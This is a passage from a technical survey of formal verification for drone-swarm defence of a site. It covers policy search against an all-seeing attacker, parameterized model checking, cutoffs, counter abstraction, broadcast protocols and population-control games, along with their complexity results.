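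Drones have limited endurance, which removes the undecidability. If every drone must land within 1,200 steps, there are finitely many sequences of observations and therefore finitely many policies. A program could in principle try them all. The number of policies is also finite if each interceptor's software has a fixed amount of memory.

### Fixing Blue's policy and letting Red see everything

An analyst checking existing software can avoid most of these difficulties. The first step is to put Blue's policy into the model. This leaves Blue with no choices, so the analyst doesn't have to search for policies that fit together. If an interceptor's software stores eight bits, those bits become part of the interceptor's local state and multiply k by 256.

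Fixing Blue's policy matters more here than any assumption about Red. The opponent in Dima and Ţiplea's problem sees everything, and Bernstein and colleagues' problem has no opponent. Both problems are hard because they require finding policies for teammates with different information. In Finkbeiner and Schewe's example of an environment and five processors arranged in a two-way ring, synthesis is undecidable, but it becomes decidable if the program of one particular processor is fixed in advance.

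The remaining task is to search over Red's policies. If each attacker acts on its own sensors, Red's planning problem is the kind Bernstein and colleagues studied. The second step therefore replaces the attackers in the model with a single commander who sees the whole joint state and controls every attacker perfectly. The table shows how this replacement changes the difficulty of finding Red's best attack on a fixed Blue policy. It assumes that chance events have probabilities, the battle has fewer steps than states, and the input lists all joint states.

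| Red in the model | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Two or more attackers, each acting on its own observations | NEXP-complete |
| One commander with a partial view | PSPACE-complete |
| One commander who sees everything | P-complete |

If the model has no probabilities, the only question is whether the graph contains a path from a permitted start to a breach. This is a reachability problem, which ordinary model checkers handle. The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of units, so the limits on exhaustive search still apply.

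The all-seeing commander over-approximates attackers who see less or coordinate badly, because it can imitate them by ignoring what it sees. A proof against it therefore covers them too. Assuming a more limited attacker is unsafe. Guan, Afshari and Tsiotras (2023) treat each team as a density in *Zero-Sum Games between Large-Population Teams*, and warn that assuming the opposing team's members all use the same strategy may substantially underestimate that team.

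### False alarms and lost guarantees at the defended site

If Blue's policy is fixed and involves no probabilities, letting Red see everything in the model usually causes no false alarms. For example, the model checker may find a run in which an attacker turns just as an interceptor behind a hill commits to the wrong side. A real attacker could not see the interceptor, but it could turn at that moment by luck, and a worst-case claim has to cover that too. The alarm is false only if the opponent model restricts Red in some other way, such as by requiring all attackers to run the same program and therefore react identically to identical sensor readings.

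Probabilities change this, because an all-seeing Red can exploit the outcomes of chance events. Suppose ten interceptors each guard a separate approach to the site, and each independently has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that stops it from firing. A single attacker that knows nothing about the faults gets through with probability 10%, whichever approach it takes. An all-seeing attacker gets through whenever at least one interceptor is faulty, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If the requirement is that the attacker gets through at most 15% of the time, the real defence meets it but the model checker reports a failure.

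In this example the analyst can remove the false alarm by waiting until an interceptor tries to fire before drawing at random whether it is faulty. Red then has no fault to see in advance, and the computed probability falls back to 10%. This is legitimate as long as the fault has no visible effect before then and each interceptor fires only once. Otherwise the analyst has to hide the fault from Red explicitly, which means solving the harder problem of a commander with a partial view.

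The all-seeing Red can also make a useful defence look worthless. The interceptor described earlier must commit to one of two approaches before it can see the attacker. If it chooses by coin toss, and the attacker must also commit without seeing that choice, the interceptor stops the attacker half the time. An all-seeing attacker waits for the interceptor to commit and then takes the other approach, so it always gets through. A search for Blue policies against this Red would find none that guarantees Blue any chance of success. Decoys and camouflage also lose their value against an all-seeing Red.

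Random choices keep some of their value against a Red that sees everything, if Red has to commit before they are made. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example that corresponds to an attacker hiding behind one of two hills while an interceptor chooses one to search, with the attacker free to choose again after each wrong guess. The attacker can evade any fixed search order forever, but an interceptor that tosses a coin each time eventually finds it with probability 1. The chance that the attacker is still free after ten searches is 1 in 1,024. A model checker that ignores probabilities would report the run in which every guess is wrong.

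Chatterjee and colleagues also note that randomising does not help in this way with safety properties, which state that something never happens. If any policy keeps such a property true with probability 1 against an all-seeing opponent, some policy that doesn't randomise guarantees it outright. So if Blue must ensure that at most q attackers ever reach the site, randomising helps only if the requirement allows some chance of failure.

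### What worst-case complexity implies about a particular battle

A hardness result rules out an algorithm that is fast on every problem in an infinite family, so no supplier can honestly promise a tool that quickly finds a policy for every battle of any size. It does not show that a particular battle is hard. For instance, Šámal and Valla report that the guarding game can be solved in polynomial time if the intruder's territory is a single path, but is NP-complete if the territory is a tree and PSPACE-complete if it has one-way links and no loops. Adding one link that creates a loop is enough to allow the constructions behind their own E-completeness proof.

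Hardness proofs often rely on specially constructed cases. In *Area Protection in Adversarial Path-Finding Scenarios with Multiple Mobile Agents on Graphs*, Ivanová and Surynek (2017) prove that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether a team of defenders can protect an area by blocking every attacker. Their proof uses corridors of exactly chosen lengths, and in parts of the construction a defender that arrives one step late loses its target. A real site may contain nothing similar, although an attacker who knows the layout will look for timings that hurt the defence.

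Ivanová and Surynek also tested simple rules for placing defenders in a restricted version of the problem, where each defender is assigned one position at the start. The most successful rule was to simulate the attackers' routes, find the bottlenecks and block them. This often protected the area even when the attackers significantly outnumbered the defenders. The attackers in these tests followed a particular path-finding algorithm, so the results are not worst-case guarantees. But a planner can use such a rule to propose a policy and then check it with a model checker against an all-seeing Red. The rule doesn't have to guarantee a good policy, because the model checker tests the policy it proposes.

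## Proving a property for a swarm of any size

The force claim is meant to hold for every m, so checking each size separately would never end. Parameterized verification tries to prove a property for every number of units at once. The simplest case is a single swarm in a finite environment, which can include a fixed number of attackers because finitely many attackers with finitely many local states form one finite machine. The problem is harder when the number of attackers is unknown.

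All units are copies of a template, which lists the local states and the permitted moves. S(m) stands for the system that consists of m copies and the environment. The parameterized model checking problem asks whether

∀m ≥ j: S(m) ⊨ φ

Here φ is the property, ⊨ means "satisfies", and j is the number of units that φ involves. For example, j = 1 for "no interceptor fires outside the box" and j = 2 for "no two interceptors collide". Because the units are identical, a proof about interceptor 1 covers every interceptor, and a proof about interceptors 1 and 2 covers every pair.

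### Why no algorithm works for every swarm

A program that runs a model checker on m = 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually find a violation if one exists. If none exists, the program runs forever, and the analyst never learns that the property holds. No program can solve this problem for all swarms, because parameterized model checking is undecidable. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved this in a 1986 paper, which Apt looked back on in *Two three pages papers* (2012).

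The reason is that a large enough swarm can carry out any computation. Esparza (2014), in *Keeping a Crowd Safe*, sketches the argument with a line of units that imitates a Turing machine, with one unit per tape cell. Each unit stores the symbol in its cell, whether the machine's head is there and, if so, the machine's internal state, which takes only finitely many local states. To move the head, a unit sends a message to its left or right neighbour. The head starts at the first cell and moves at most one cell per step, so n units can simulate n steps.

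A machine that halts uses finitely many cells, so a swarm with that many units reaches the halting state, but no swarm of any size reaches it if the machine never halts. An algorithm that could always decide whether some swarm reaches a given state would therefore decide whether any given machine halts, which is impossible.

The units in this construction must be able to identify their place in the line. Esparza explains that swarms of identical units without identity numbers are less powerful, and that an algorithm can decide whether any unit in such a swarm ever reaches a bad state if the units communicate by the usual means. A rule such as "the lowest-numbered interceptor takes the target" relies on identity numbers, so it can put a swarm outside the decidable cases.

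The construction also needs unlimited time, which drones don't have. In 1,200 steps the head can visit at most 1,201 cells, so checking a line of 1,201 units would determine whether the property holds for every size of swarm in this family. But that is far more interacting units than exhaustive search can handle.

Undecidability doesn't prevent proofs about particular swarms. An engineer may find an invariant by hand, and some automatic methods succeed on many swarms and stop without an answer on the rest.

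### Cutoffs

A cutoff is a number of units c such that each larger swarm satisfies φ exactly when S(c) does. An analyst who knows the cutoff only has to check the sizes from j to c.

Some swarms have no cutoff. For example, if drones pair off and φ says that every drone eventually has a partner, φ is true for even numbers of drones and false for odd ones, however large the swarm. Even when three, four and five drones all give the same answer, five may not be a cutoff. If the site has 12 landing pads, a fault might appear only when a thirteenth drone tries to land. Proving a cutoff therefore requires an argument that covers all larger swarms.

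### Recording which local states are occupied

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, use a counter abstraction to make such an argument. Their abstract model tracks the exact state of each of the j units that φ mentions. For the other units, it records only which local states at least one of them occupies. Four local states give 15 possible records, one for each non-empty set of states.

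Suppose that all the other drones are waiting, so the record is {waiting}, and one of them takes off in pursuit of an attacker. The abstract model has two versions of this move:

- In a "grow" move, at least one other drone is still waiting, and the record becomes {waiting, pursuing}.
- In a "shrink" move, the drone was the last one waiting, and the record becomes {pursuing}.

The record omits how many drones were waiting, so the model allows both moves. Some actions, such as the tick of a shared clock, involve every unit at once. The model allows such an action only if every occupied state permits it, and then updates all those states together.

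A proof about the abstract model carries over to real swarms because every real run has a matching abstract run. When a drone that φ doesn't mention changes state, the abstract move is "grow" if another such drone remains in the old state and "shrink" if none does. The drones that φ mentions do the same things in both runs. So if no abstract run violates φ, no real run does either, for any m greater than j. The analyst checks S(j) separately.

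A violation in the abstract model may be spurious. Suppose a control tower clears waiting drones for take-off one at a time, and drones never return to waiting. In a swarm of 50, drone 1 gets its turn after at most 49 others. In the abstract model, every take-off by another drone can be a "grow" move, so the other waiting drones may never run out and drone 1 may never take off. The model checker then reports a violation of "drone 1 eventually takes off", although every real swarm satisfies it.

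The size of the abstract model doesn't depend on m, but it grows exponentially with k. There are 2^k − 1 possible records, or about 1.3 × 10^30 for 100 local states. For the interceptor with 2,401 local states there are about 6 × 10^722, far more than the 6 × 10^104 lists of counts for a swarm of exactly fifty. Symbolic search can sometimes handle this many records, but the method suits large swarms of very simple units.

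### Testing whether a size is a cutoff

If the abstract model violates φ, Kouvaros and Lomuscio look for a cutoff. They try c = j + 1, j + 2 and so on, each time comparing the real swarm S(c) with an abstract model that follows c − 1 units exactly. The real swarm passes this simulation test if, whenever a unit mentioned in φ can act in the abstract model, the real swarm can reach a situation in which the same unit does the same thing.

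The abstract model includes the behaviour of every larger swarm. If S(c) can reproduce all of it, adding units cannot give the units in φ anything new to do. But it might stop them from doing something, because an action that all units must take together can fail if one extra unit is in the wrong state. The test therefore also requires that extra units can always reach a state where they can take part. A size that passes both parts of the test is a cutoff, but the search may never find one.

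The method does not allow φ to refer to the next step. Adding units adds moves between any two moves of drone 1, so the meaning of a claim such as "drone 1 lands within 60 steps" would depend on the size of the swarm. An analyst who wants to verify a deadline has to build a clock into the model.

### The alpha algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid

Kouvaros and Lomuscio tried the method on the alpha algorithm, a set of rules that should keep simple robots together in a cluster. Each robot counts the robots within radio range and is connected if the count reaches a threshold, α. It is always in one of two modes, forward or coherence, and follows these rules:

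| Mode | If connected | If not connected |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Keep going | Turn around and switch to coherence |
| Coherence | Make a random 90° turn and switch to forward | Keep going |

The robots move on a 5 × 5 grid that wraps round, so a robot that leaves at the eastern edge returns at the western one. They all start in the same cell, and each picks a direction at random. In every round, each robot moves one cell and then updates its mode. The radio range is one cell and α is 2. This number apparently includes the robot itself, since two robots travelling together count as connected. The environment counts the robots in each cell only up to three, so it remains finite for any number of robots.

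The property is that every robot knows it will be connected infinitely often. In logics of this kind, a robot knows something if it is true in every situation the robot can't tell apart from the current one.

Dixon and colleagues had already found in 2012 that three robots can violate this property. Two set off east and the third sets off west. After one move the third robot is out of range of the pair, so it turns round and follows them. The pair stays connected and keeps going east at the same speed as the third robot. On a ring of five columns, the third robot therefore stays two cells behind the pair, which is also three cells ahead of it, and the radio reaches only one cell.

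Model checking found connectedness false for one robot, true for two and false for three. It is also false for every larger swarm, because the simulation test showed that three robots are a cutoff. Kouvaros and Lomuscio ran this test after their abstract model violated the property, which was inconclusive by itself. The counterexample also extends directly to larger swarms, because all the robots except one can set off east.

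The simulation test took about nine minutes, and checking the three-robot system, which has 177,243 states, took another 15 seconds. Direct checking took 197 seconds for five robots and timed out at seven. Without the cutoff, the tool could not have shown that the algorithm also fails for seven or more robots.

The result holds for this grid and these settings. The model has no collision avoidance, so robots can share a cell. Real robots that swerve around each other may behave differently. To use the method for the defended site, an analyst would have to model the attackers as part of the environment. If there are n attackers with k local states each, the environment has up to k^n states, so a proof for every m is feasible only for small n.

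### When the abstraction gives no false alarms

In some swarms, any number of units can copy a move that one unit makes. If one drone can go from waiting to pursuing, so can every other waiting drone, either in the same step or straight afterwards. The exact number of drones in each state therefore matters much less. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Precise (0,1)-Counter Abstraction* (Eichler, Jacobs and Weil-Kennedy, 2024) proves that, for such swarms, an abstract model that records only which states are occupied is exact for safety properties. Every violation in the abstract model is also a violation in some sufficiently large real swarm.

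Their result covers lossy broadcast (where any receiver may miss a message), moves that require some other unit to be in a given state, signals that all units react to together, and shared memory without locks. Checking these systems is PSPACE-complete in general, so the worst case is still hard, but the computation required depends on the template and not on the number of units.

The ability to copy moves also limits what a swarm can guarantee. If one interceptor can start chasing attacker 4, then in some larger swarm two can chase it at once. With lossy radio alone, no policy can both let interceptors chase attacker 4 and ensure, for every m, that only one does so at a time.

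Adding a rule such as "take the target only if no other drone has it" would prevent this copying. But Eichler and colleagues note that verification becomes undecidable if a unit's individual moves can depend both on at least one unit being in a given state and on no unit being in a given state. The abstraction also stops being exact if messages always arrive, or if two units must meet to exchange a message.

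### Searching backwards from a bad state

Reliable broadcast, in which every unit hears every message, needs a different method. Esparza, Finkel and Mayr proved in 1999 that an algorithm can decide whether any unit of such a swarm can ever reach a bad state, by working backwards from the bad states.

In a small example, each drone is waiting, pursuing, returning or destroyed, and all drones start out waiting. A waiting drone can begin a pursuit, and as it does so it broadcasts a message that makes every other pursuing drone return. A returning drone can land and wait again. Two pursuing drones can collide, which destroys both. The property to prove is that no drone is ever destroyed.

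The search starts with every situation in which at least one drone is destroyed. It then adds the situations that can lead there in one step, and repeats this until it finds nothing new or reaches a possible starting situation. The table shows what each round adds, both for reliable radio and for radio messages that drones may miss.

| Round | Every drone hears the message | Drones may miss the message |
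|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least one destroyed | At least one destroyed |
| 1 | At least two pursuing | At least two pursuing |
| 2 | Nothing new | At least one waiting and one pursuing |
| 3 | | At least two waiting, or at least one returning and one pursuing |

With reliable radio, a drone that begins a pursuit sends all other pursuers home, so no step can produce two pursuers from fewer than two. The search stops, and the property holds for every m because no swarm of waiting drones is on the list. The search also finds the invariant that at most one drone is pursuing and none is destroyed. With unreliable radio, the search stops at round 3, because the list then includes every swarm of at least two waiting drones. Any swarm that starts with more than one drone can therefore have a collision.

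Every entry in the table has the form "at least so many drones in these states". This form is enough because extra drones can't undo a violation. If a broadcast leads from one situation to a bad one, it still does so when more drones are present, because the drones that caused the violation end up in the same states as before. Systems with this feature belong to a class called well-structured systems.

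The search always stops. Each entry can be written as a list of minimum counts, one for each local state. If every count in an entry is at least as large as the matching count in an earlier entry, the earlier entry already covers it and the new one adds nothing. Every infinite sequence of such lists contains a list that an earlier one covers, so the search must eventually run out of new entries.

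However, this may take extremely long. With two local states, an entry of (3, 5) rules out any later entry with at least three units in the first state and at least five in the second. It doesn't rule out (2, 1,000,000), and the search could then go on to (2, 999,999), (2, 999,998) and so on. With more local states, sequences can become vastly longer. Esparza reports a result by Schmitz and Schnoebelen that the time for reliable broadcast grows faster than any primitive recursive function. These functions include towers of exponentials whose height increases with the size of the input.

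### How communication affects the cost

How hard it is to prove a property for every m depends mainly on the property and on how the units communicate. Coverability is the basic question of whether at least one unit can reach a bad state. Synchronization is the question of whether all units can be in a given state at the same time, such as whether every interceptor at the defended site could be refuelling at once.

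| How identical units interact | Coverability | Synchronization |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings of two units | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Lossy broadcast | Polynomial time | In NP |
| Reliable broadcast, no state both sends and receives | PSPACE-complete | Ackermann-complete |
| Reliable broadcast | Ackermann-complete | Undecidable |
| Shared counters, with tests for zero | Undecidable | Undecidable |

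"Ackermann-complete" refers to the enormous running times just described. In the easiest case in the table, units interact only when two of them meet. Checking coverability then requires only a list of the local states that some unit can reach. The algorithm starts with the initial state. Whenever two units in listed states could meet and move to new states, it adds those states to the list. Because m is unlimited, there are always enough units to fill every listed state. For the interceptor with 2,401 local states, the list can grow at most 2,400 times. A question about swarms of every size can therefore be much easier to answer than the same question about a swarm of exactly 50.

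This no longer holds if one unit differs from the rest. Esparza explains that with a single leader, coverability becomes EXPSPACE-complete, so some inputs need an exponential amount of memory. The leader lets the swarm control exactly how many units make a move, so a list of reachable states is no longer enough. One attacker in the environment has the same effect as a leader if it meets interceptors one at a time.

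The difficulty here is the same as for Petri nets, in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. Each place represents a local state, and each token in it represents a unit in that state. Deciding whether a place can ever hold at least a given number of tokens is EXPSPACE-complete. *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (Roupin, 2026) notes that deciding whether the net can reach one exact distribution of tokens is Ackermann-complete. An analyst should therefore prefer properties of the form "at least one unit" to properties about exact numbers.

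A reliable broadcast can move all the units in one state to another state in a single step, however many there are. Ordinary Petri nets have no such move. *Wait-Only Broadcast Protocols are Easier to Verify* (Guillou, Sangnier and Sznajder, 2025) studies swarms in which no state allows a unit both to send and to receive, so a drone would have to stop listening before it could transmit. Units waiting in the same state react to messages together, so the algorithm doesn't have to count them as exactly. This restriction makes synchronization decidable, though still Ackermann-complete. It also makes it decidable whether a unit can repeat an action forever, which is undecidable for unrestricted broadcast.

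Roupin studies units that share counters, which any unit can raise, lower or test for zero. Both questions are undecidable if units can test for zero and the number of counters is unlimited. Removing the tests makes both solvable in polynomial time, even though coverability for a single unit with the same counters is EXPSPACE-complete. The polynomial-time result requires every counter to start at zero. If a counter starts at one, the first unit to lower it becomes a leader, and the problem is hard again. A count of free landing pads would normally start above zero, so the polynomial-time result does not apply to it.

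A chain of command is also hard to verify. *On Parameterized Verification Over Tree Topologies* (2026) examines units that meet only along the links of a tree. Even with a fixed limit on the number of phases in a run, checking safety is EXPSPACE-complete. If the limit is part of the input, the check needs doubly exponential memory.

All these results concern the hardest templates, and some practical tools do much better on ordinary ones. Esparza mentions that coverability algorithms and related approximations have proved the safety of a large number of multithreaded programs.

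### Grids of unknown size

The alpha algorithm result covers only a 5 × 5 grid. If a proof has to cover every possible map, the size of the map becomes a parameter too. *Parameterised Verification of Autonomous Mobile-Agents in Static but Unknown Environments* (Rubin, 2015) shows that, even for a single robot, it is undecidable whether there is a rectangular grid on which the robot halts. The robot only needs to move one cell at a time and detect when it is at the edge. Its column and row act as two counters. A step east adds one to the first counter, a step west subtracts one, and the counter is zero when the robot is at the western edge. A machine with two such counters can carry out any computation.

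The same result holds with only two robots on a line, since each robot's position can serve as a counter. Rubin gives an algorithm for a single robot on simpler families of maps, such as lines, rings and trees.

*Automatic Verification of Multi-Agent Systems in Parameterised Grid-Environments* (Aminof, Murano and colleagues, 2016) shows that the problem is decidable, and in PSPACE, for a fixed number of robots on grids of any size, under two restrictions. The number of obstacles must have a limit, although their sizes and positions can vary. The robots also can't travel a set distance, so a robot can "go east until past this wall" but can't "go east one cell".

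The example is a guard robot that must walk along every wall of every building. It carries one beacon, which it drops to mark its current row before circling a building, so that it can return to that row afterwards. The algorithm can check such a patrol on all grids with a given number of buildings, whatever their dimensions.

Weakening either restriction makes the problem undecidable. Robots that can move exactly one cell can use their coordinates as counters even on an empty grid. If the number of obstacles has no limit, a robot in a city with regular streets can count blocks instead of cells. This seriously limits verification for drones, which often navigate by coordinates. It doesn't affect a proof for one site with a known, finite map, but no general algorithm can certify coordinate-based software for sites of every size.

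### Swarms that act at random

Counter abstraction also works when units behave randomly, but it then gives only a one-way guarantee. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2019) adds probabilities to the "grow" and "shrink" moves. A scheduler chooses which robot acts and what it does so as to maximise the probability of a given event, and the outcome of each action is random. If that maximum probability is at most x in the abstract model, it is at most x in every larger swarm. A force claim with unreliable weapons needs a bound of this form, where the scheduler makes Red's choices and the event is that more than q attackers reach the site.

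Lomuscio and Pirovano's test case is a swarm of foraging robots. A resting robot starts to search with probability 0.5, and a searching robot finds food with probability 0.3 at each step. The food is up to three steps away, and a robot gives up after three steps without success. They proved that, however many robots take part, the probability that the swarm brings home two units of food is at most 0.5 within six time steps, 0.9 within ten and 0.99 within 14. Konur, Dixon and Fisher's earlier study of foraging relied on rounded averages, so it gave no such bound.

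The true probabilities may be lower. The tool's failure to confirm a bound of 0.25 for six steps doesn't show that any real swarm exceeds 0.25, because some runs of the abstract model need an endless supply of robots. For the same reason, the method can't verify protocols that work only because the swarm is finite, such as some that robots use to settle on a common opinion.

The abstract model for these foraging robots, which covers swarms of any size, has 277,593 states and took 48 seconds to build. When Lomuscio and Pirovano raised both the maximum distance to the food and the search time from three steps to four, the program hit its 150-second time limit.

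## When the number of opponents, or of both sides, is unknown

The methods for swarms of any size let the number of Blue units vary but require a small, fixed number of attackers. One way to cover every number n of attackers is to swap the roles, so that the attackers become copies of a template and the whole Blue force becomes one finite machine in the environment.

### One cannon against any number of attackers

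Felli, Gianola and Montali (2020), in *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a robot swarm that attacks a position defended by a single cannon. Each attacker must first move to waypoint A or waypoint B, and from there to the target. Snow may block some of the paths, and nobody knows in advance which ones. The two sides take turns, and the cannon has two weapons:

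- **The pulse** closes one waypoint at a time. No attacker can move to that waypoint, but attackers already there can move on.
- **The blast** hits one waypoint and destroys at least one attacker there. The cannon can fire it only at a waypoint with attackers, and can keep the pulse going while it fires.

An obvious plan for the cannon is to aim the pulse at A from the start and blast B whenever attackers are there. This always stops a single attacker, because even if every path is clear, the attacker can only go to B, where the next blast destroys it. But if two attackers move to B together, the blast may destroy only one, and the other then reaches the target. If n attackers move together, up to n − 1 can get through.

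If each blast instead destroys everything at the waypoint and the cannon never runs out of blasts, the plan stops every attacker, however many there are.

Felli and colleagues represent the two kinds of blast with two rules for actions that several units share. An interleaved model requires at least one of the units that can take part in the action to do so, while a concurrent model requires all of them to. The cannon's plan is therefore safe only in the concurrent model.

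### Searching backwards for every number of attackers

Felli and colleagues cover every n by searching backwards from the bad states. Esparza, Finkel and Mayr's method for reliable broadcast also searches backwards, but it represents sets of states with lists of minimum counts, while this one uses logical formulas. The model stores the attackers' data, such as their locations and whether the cannon has destroyed them, in arrays with one entry per attacker. The arrays have no fixed length, so the formula "there is an attacker whose location is the target" describes the bad states for all values of n at once. The search then works back one step at a time. If it reaches a possible starting state, the system is unsafe, and if it stops finding new states without reaching one, the system is safe.

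An SMT solver, a SAT solver extended to handle data, runs both checks. The table shows the search for the cannon's plan when all paths are clear. It leaves out waypoint A because the pulse keeps that waypoint closed.

| Steps back | Side to move | If a blast may destroy only one | If a blast destroys all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either | An attacker at the target | An attacker at the target |
| 1 | Attackers | At least one attacker at B | At least one attacker at B |
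| 2 | Cannon | At least two attackers at B | Nothing new |
| 3 | Attackers | At least two attackers, each at the start or at B | |
| 4 | Cannon | At least two attackers at the start | |

With the weaker blast, the search reaches a starting state after four steps, so any raid of two or more attackers can succeed. With the stronger blast, the search stops after two steps because the cannon never leaves a surviving attacker at B, so the plan is safe for every n.

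Felli and colleagues prove three theorems about the search:

- In interleaved models, every answer is correct, and the search always finds an attack if one exists. If the system is safe, however, the search may run forever.
- In concurrent models, the search also finds every attack, and a "safe" answer is always correct. But an "unsafe" answer may be a false alarm, because the method can't fully enforce conditions about all units and may let some units drop out of the run.
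- In interleaved models, the search always stops if all the conditions are local, which means that they never compare the data of two different units. "One attacker is at A and another is at A" is local, but "two attackers are at the same place" is not.

The conditions in the cannon scenario are local, so an algorithm can decide whether any number of attackers could reach the target.

### What the SAFE tool found

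Felli and colleagues' tool, SAFE (the Swarm Safety Detector), translates such models into input for MCMT, an existing model checker. On a 2015 laptop, MCMT took 2.7 seconds to find the interleaved cannon scenario unsafe. In its counterexample, the cannon aims the pulse at B, the attackers move to A, the cannon switches the pulse to A, and the attackers move on to the target.

The cannon never fires in this run. The model contained no plan for it, so the search could pick the cannon's moves as well as the attackers'. The result shows only that the cannon can lose if its moves are bad enough; it doesn't test the plan. Testing the plan would require adding it to the model, but the rule "hold fire only if nobody is at B" is a condition about all attackers, and the version of SAFE used in these experiments accepts only conditions of the form "there is an attacker that…".

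The tool can also prove that a system is safe. In another example, any number of trains share a tunnel, and a controller operates the traffic lights. There are two types of train, and one has priority. MCMT took 6.7 seconds to prove that two trains are never in the tunnel at the same time.

The running time doesn't depend on the number of attackers, because the formulas cover every number, but it grows quickly with the number of templates. When Felli and colleagues added copies of the robot template to the cannon scenario, MCMT made more than 800,000 calls to the SMT solver with three robot templates and four million with four. The templates were identical, so the extra work came only from having more possible combinations of actions. So a raid by 1,000 drones of one design is no harder to check than a raid by two of them, but a raid that mixes four designs is much harder.

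The method accepts several templates, but making Blue's interceptors copies of a second template in an interleaved model doesn't allow one proof, covering every m and every n, of a defence that relies on them. Units in such a model may sit out any step, so there are runs in which no interceptor ever acts and the defence fails. For the same reason, if n attackers can beat m interceptors in the model, they can also beat m + 1,000, so the model can't show the benefit of a larger Blue force. A concurrent model makes every interceptor act, but it can produce false alarms.

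### One order for every unit

The search above checks existing behaviour and doesn't look for a good policy. Bertrand, Dewaskar and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling a Population*, ask when a single commander can control any number of identical units. They were inspired by a yeast experiment in which biologists change the solution around all the cells at once but each cell responds differently.

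In each round of the game, the commander gives all the units the same order. The template lists the local states that a unit may move to in response, and an adversary picks one for each unit separately. The commander always sees where every unit is, and wins if all the units are in a given target state at the same time. The problem is to decide whether the commander can win for every number of units.

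This game can represent a battle in two ways. In the first, the units are Blue drones that don't respond reliably to orders. In the second, the units are Red's attackers, and the orders are Blue weapons that affect a whole area, such as the cannon's pulse. The attackers then choose their own responses, and the target state is "destroyed or driven off".

A commander who can win with m units can also win with fewer, by pretending that the missing units copy one of the real ones. So if the commander can't win with every number of units, there is a smallest number with which it loses, and it also loses with any larger number.

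Bertrand and colleagues give a small example that could be about drones. The order "scatter" sends each drone to one of ten holding points, and the adversary chooses which. Each holding point has its own recall order, which destroys the drones at that point and brings the rest home. If there are nine drones, at least one holding point is empty after they scatter, and the commander wins by giving the recall order for that point. If there are ten, the adversary can send one to each holding point, so every recall order destroys a drone. The template has |Q| = 12 local states (the start, home and the ten holding points), not counting the state for destroyed drones, and the cutoff is ten. For any number of holding points, the cutoff is |Q| − 2.

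Other cutoffs are vastly larger. Bertrand and colleagues prove that the cutoff can be doubly exponential in the number of local states, but no worse than that. Their example combines two games:

- **Splitting.** In each round, the units that are not yet home split into two groups. The commander can bring one group home, and the other has to start again. The adversary's best choice is to split the units evenly, so that each round only halves the number still out.
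- **A clock.** A few other units act as the bits of a binary counter, which the commander must keep advancing. Once the counter is full, the commander has to finish the game or lose a unit. A counter with b bits allows a number of rounds that is exponential in b.

Since the number of rounds is exponential and each round doubles the number of units that the commander can bring home, the cutoff is doubly exponential. *Optimally Controlling a Random Population* (Gimbert, Mascle and Totzke, 2026) describes a version in which a five-bit counter requires a template with only 16 local states and the cutoff is in the billions. A sixth bit takes two more local states and raises the cutoff above 10^18. Tests with a million units would find no problem with either template.

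Checking every number of units up to the cutoff is therefore infeasible. Bertrand and colleagues found an algorithm that avoids doing so and takes only exponential time. They also proved that the problem is EXPTIME-complete.

Even if the commander can always win, winning may take too long. In one example with six local states, the number of orders grows with the square of the number of units. Bertrand and colleagues' strategy needs up to 2,547 orders for 50 units, more than twice the 1,200 that fit into a 20-minute battle at one order per second.

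### Every finite swarm and an infinite one

Without the clock, the commander can win the splitting game against any finite number of units. At least one unit comes home in every round, so m units need at most m rounds. But the commander can't win against an infinite population, because an infinite group can split into two infinite groups every time, so some units are always still out.

An abstract model that records only which local states are occupied can't distinguish these two cases, because the same states may be occupied after every round. It would show a possible loss for the commander that no real swarm could cause. The counter abstraction produced a similar false alarm when waiting drones never ran out. A model that treats the swarm as a continuous density has the same problem, since a density can be halved forever.

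The infinite game is easier to solve because it needs only polynomial memory. To get the right answer for finite populations, Bertrand and colleagues also track groups of local states that units can enter but never leave, such as "home" in the splitting game. Each entry uses up at least one unit, so no finite swarm can produce a run with infinitely many entries. The algorithm therefore counts any such run as a win for the commander, which makes the answer correct for every finite number of units without having to count the units.

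### Units that respond at random

Gimbert and colleagues study the same game with units that respond at random, independently of one another. The commander must bring them all to the target state with probability 1. Colcombet, Fijalkow and Ohlmann had already proved that this problem is decidable, but gave no bound on the running time. Gimbert and colleagues prove that it is EXPTIME-complete, like the version with an adversary. Their proof shows that if the commander can win for every number of units, it can do so by tracking at most |Q| individual units in any one local state and treating the rest as a crowd. The cutoff can again be doubly exponential, but nobody has proved that it can't be larger.

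In one of their examples, the commander can win if the units respond to orders at random, but not if an adversary chooses their responses. When the commander orders the units to advance, each may stay at the start or move to a forward point. A second order sends units from the forward point to the left or right. The final order that brings units home from one side destroys any unit on the other, so the commander can safely guide only one unit home at a time. An adversary wins by keeping every unit at the start. If the units respond at random, exactly one of them will eventually be at the forward point, and the commander can bring it home and start again with the rest.

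However, "eventually" may mean a very long time. Suppose that after each order to advance, each of 50 units is equally likely to be at the start or at the forward point. The probability that exactly one is at the forward point is 50/2^50. If the commander gives one order per second, that outcome takes about 700,000 years on average to occur.

The random version suits Blue drones that respond unreliably because of wind or faults, but it gives no worst-case result if the units are Red's attackers.

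### When both sides can have any number of units

If both forces can be any size and both make choices, the usual model is a game on a vector addition system with states (VASS), which is equivalent to a Petri net. A VASS has a finite set of control states and several counters. Each move changes the control state and can raise or lower each counter by one. Counters can't go below zero, and no move can test whether a counter is zero. In a battle model, each counter holds the number of units in one local state, such as the number of attackers waiting behind a ridge.

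*Reachability Games on Extended Vector Addition Systems with States* (Brázdil, Jančar and Kučera, 2010) shows that it is undecidable who wins such games, even with only two counters. The proof uses essentially the same construction as earlier work by Abdulla, Bouajjani and d'Orso. The game imitates a two-counter machine, as Rubin's robot on a grid does, but such a machine must test its counters for zero.

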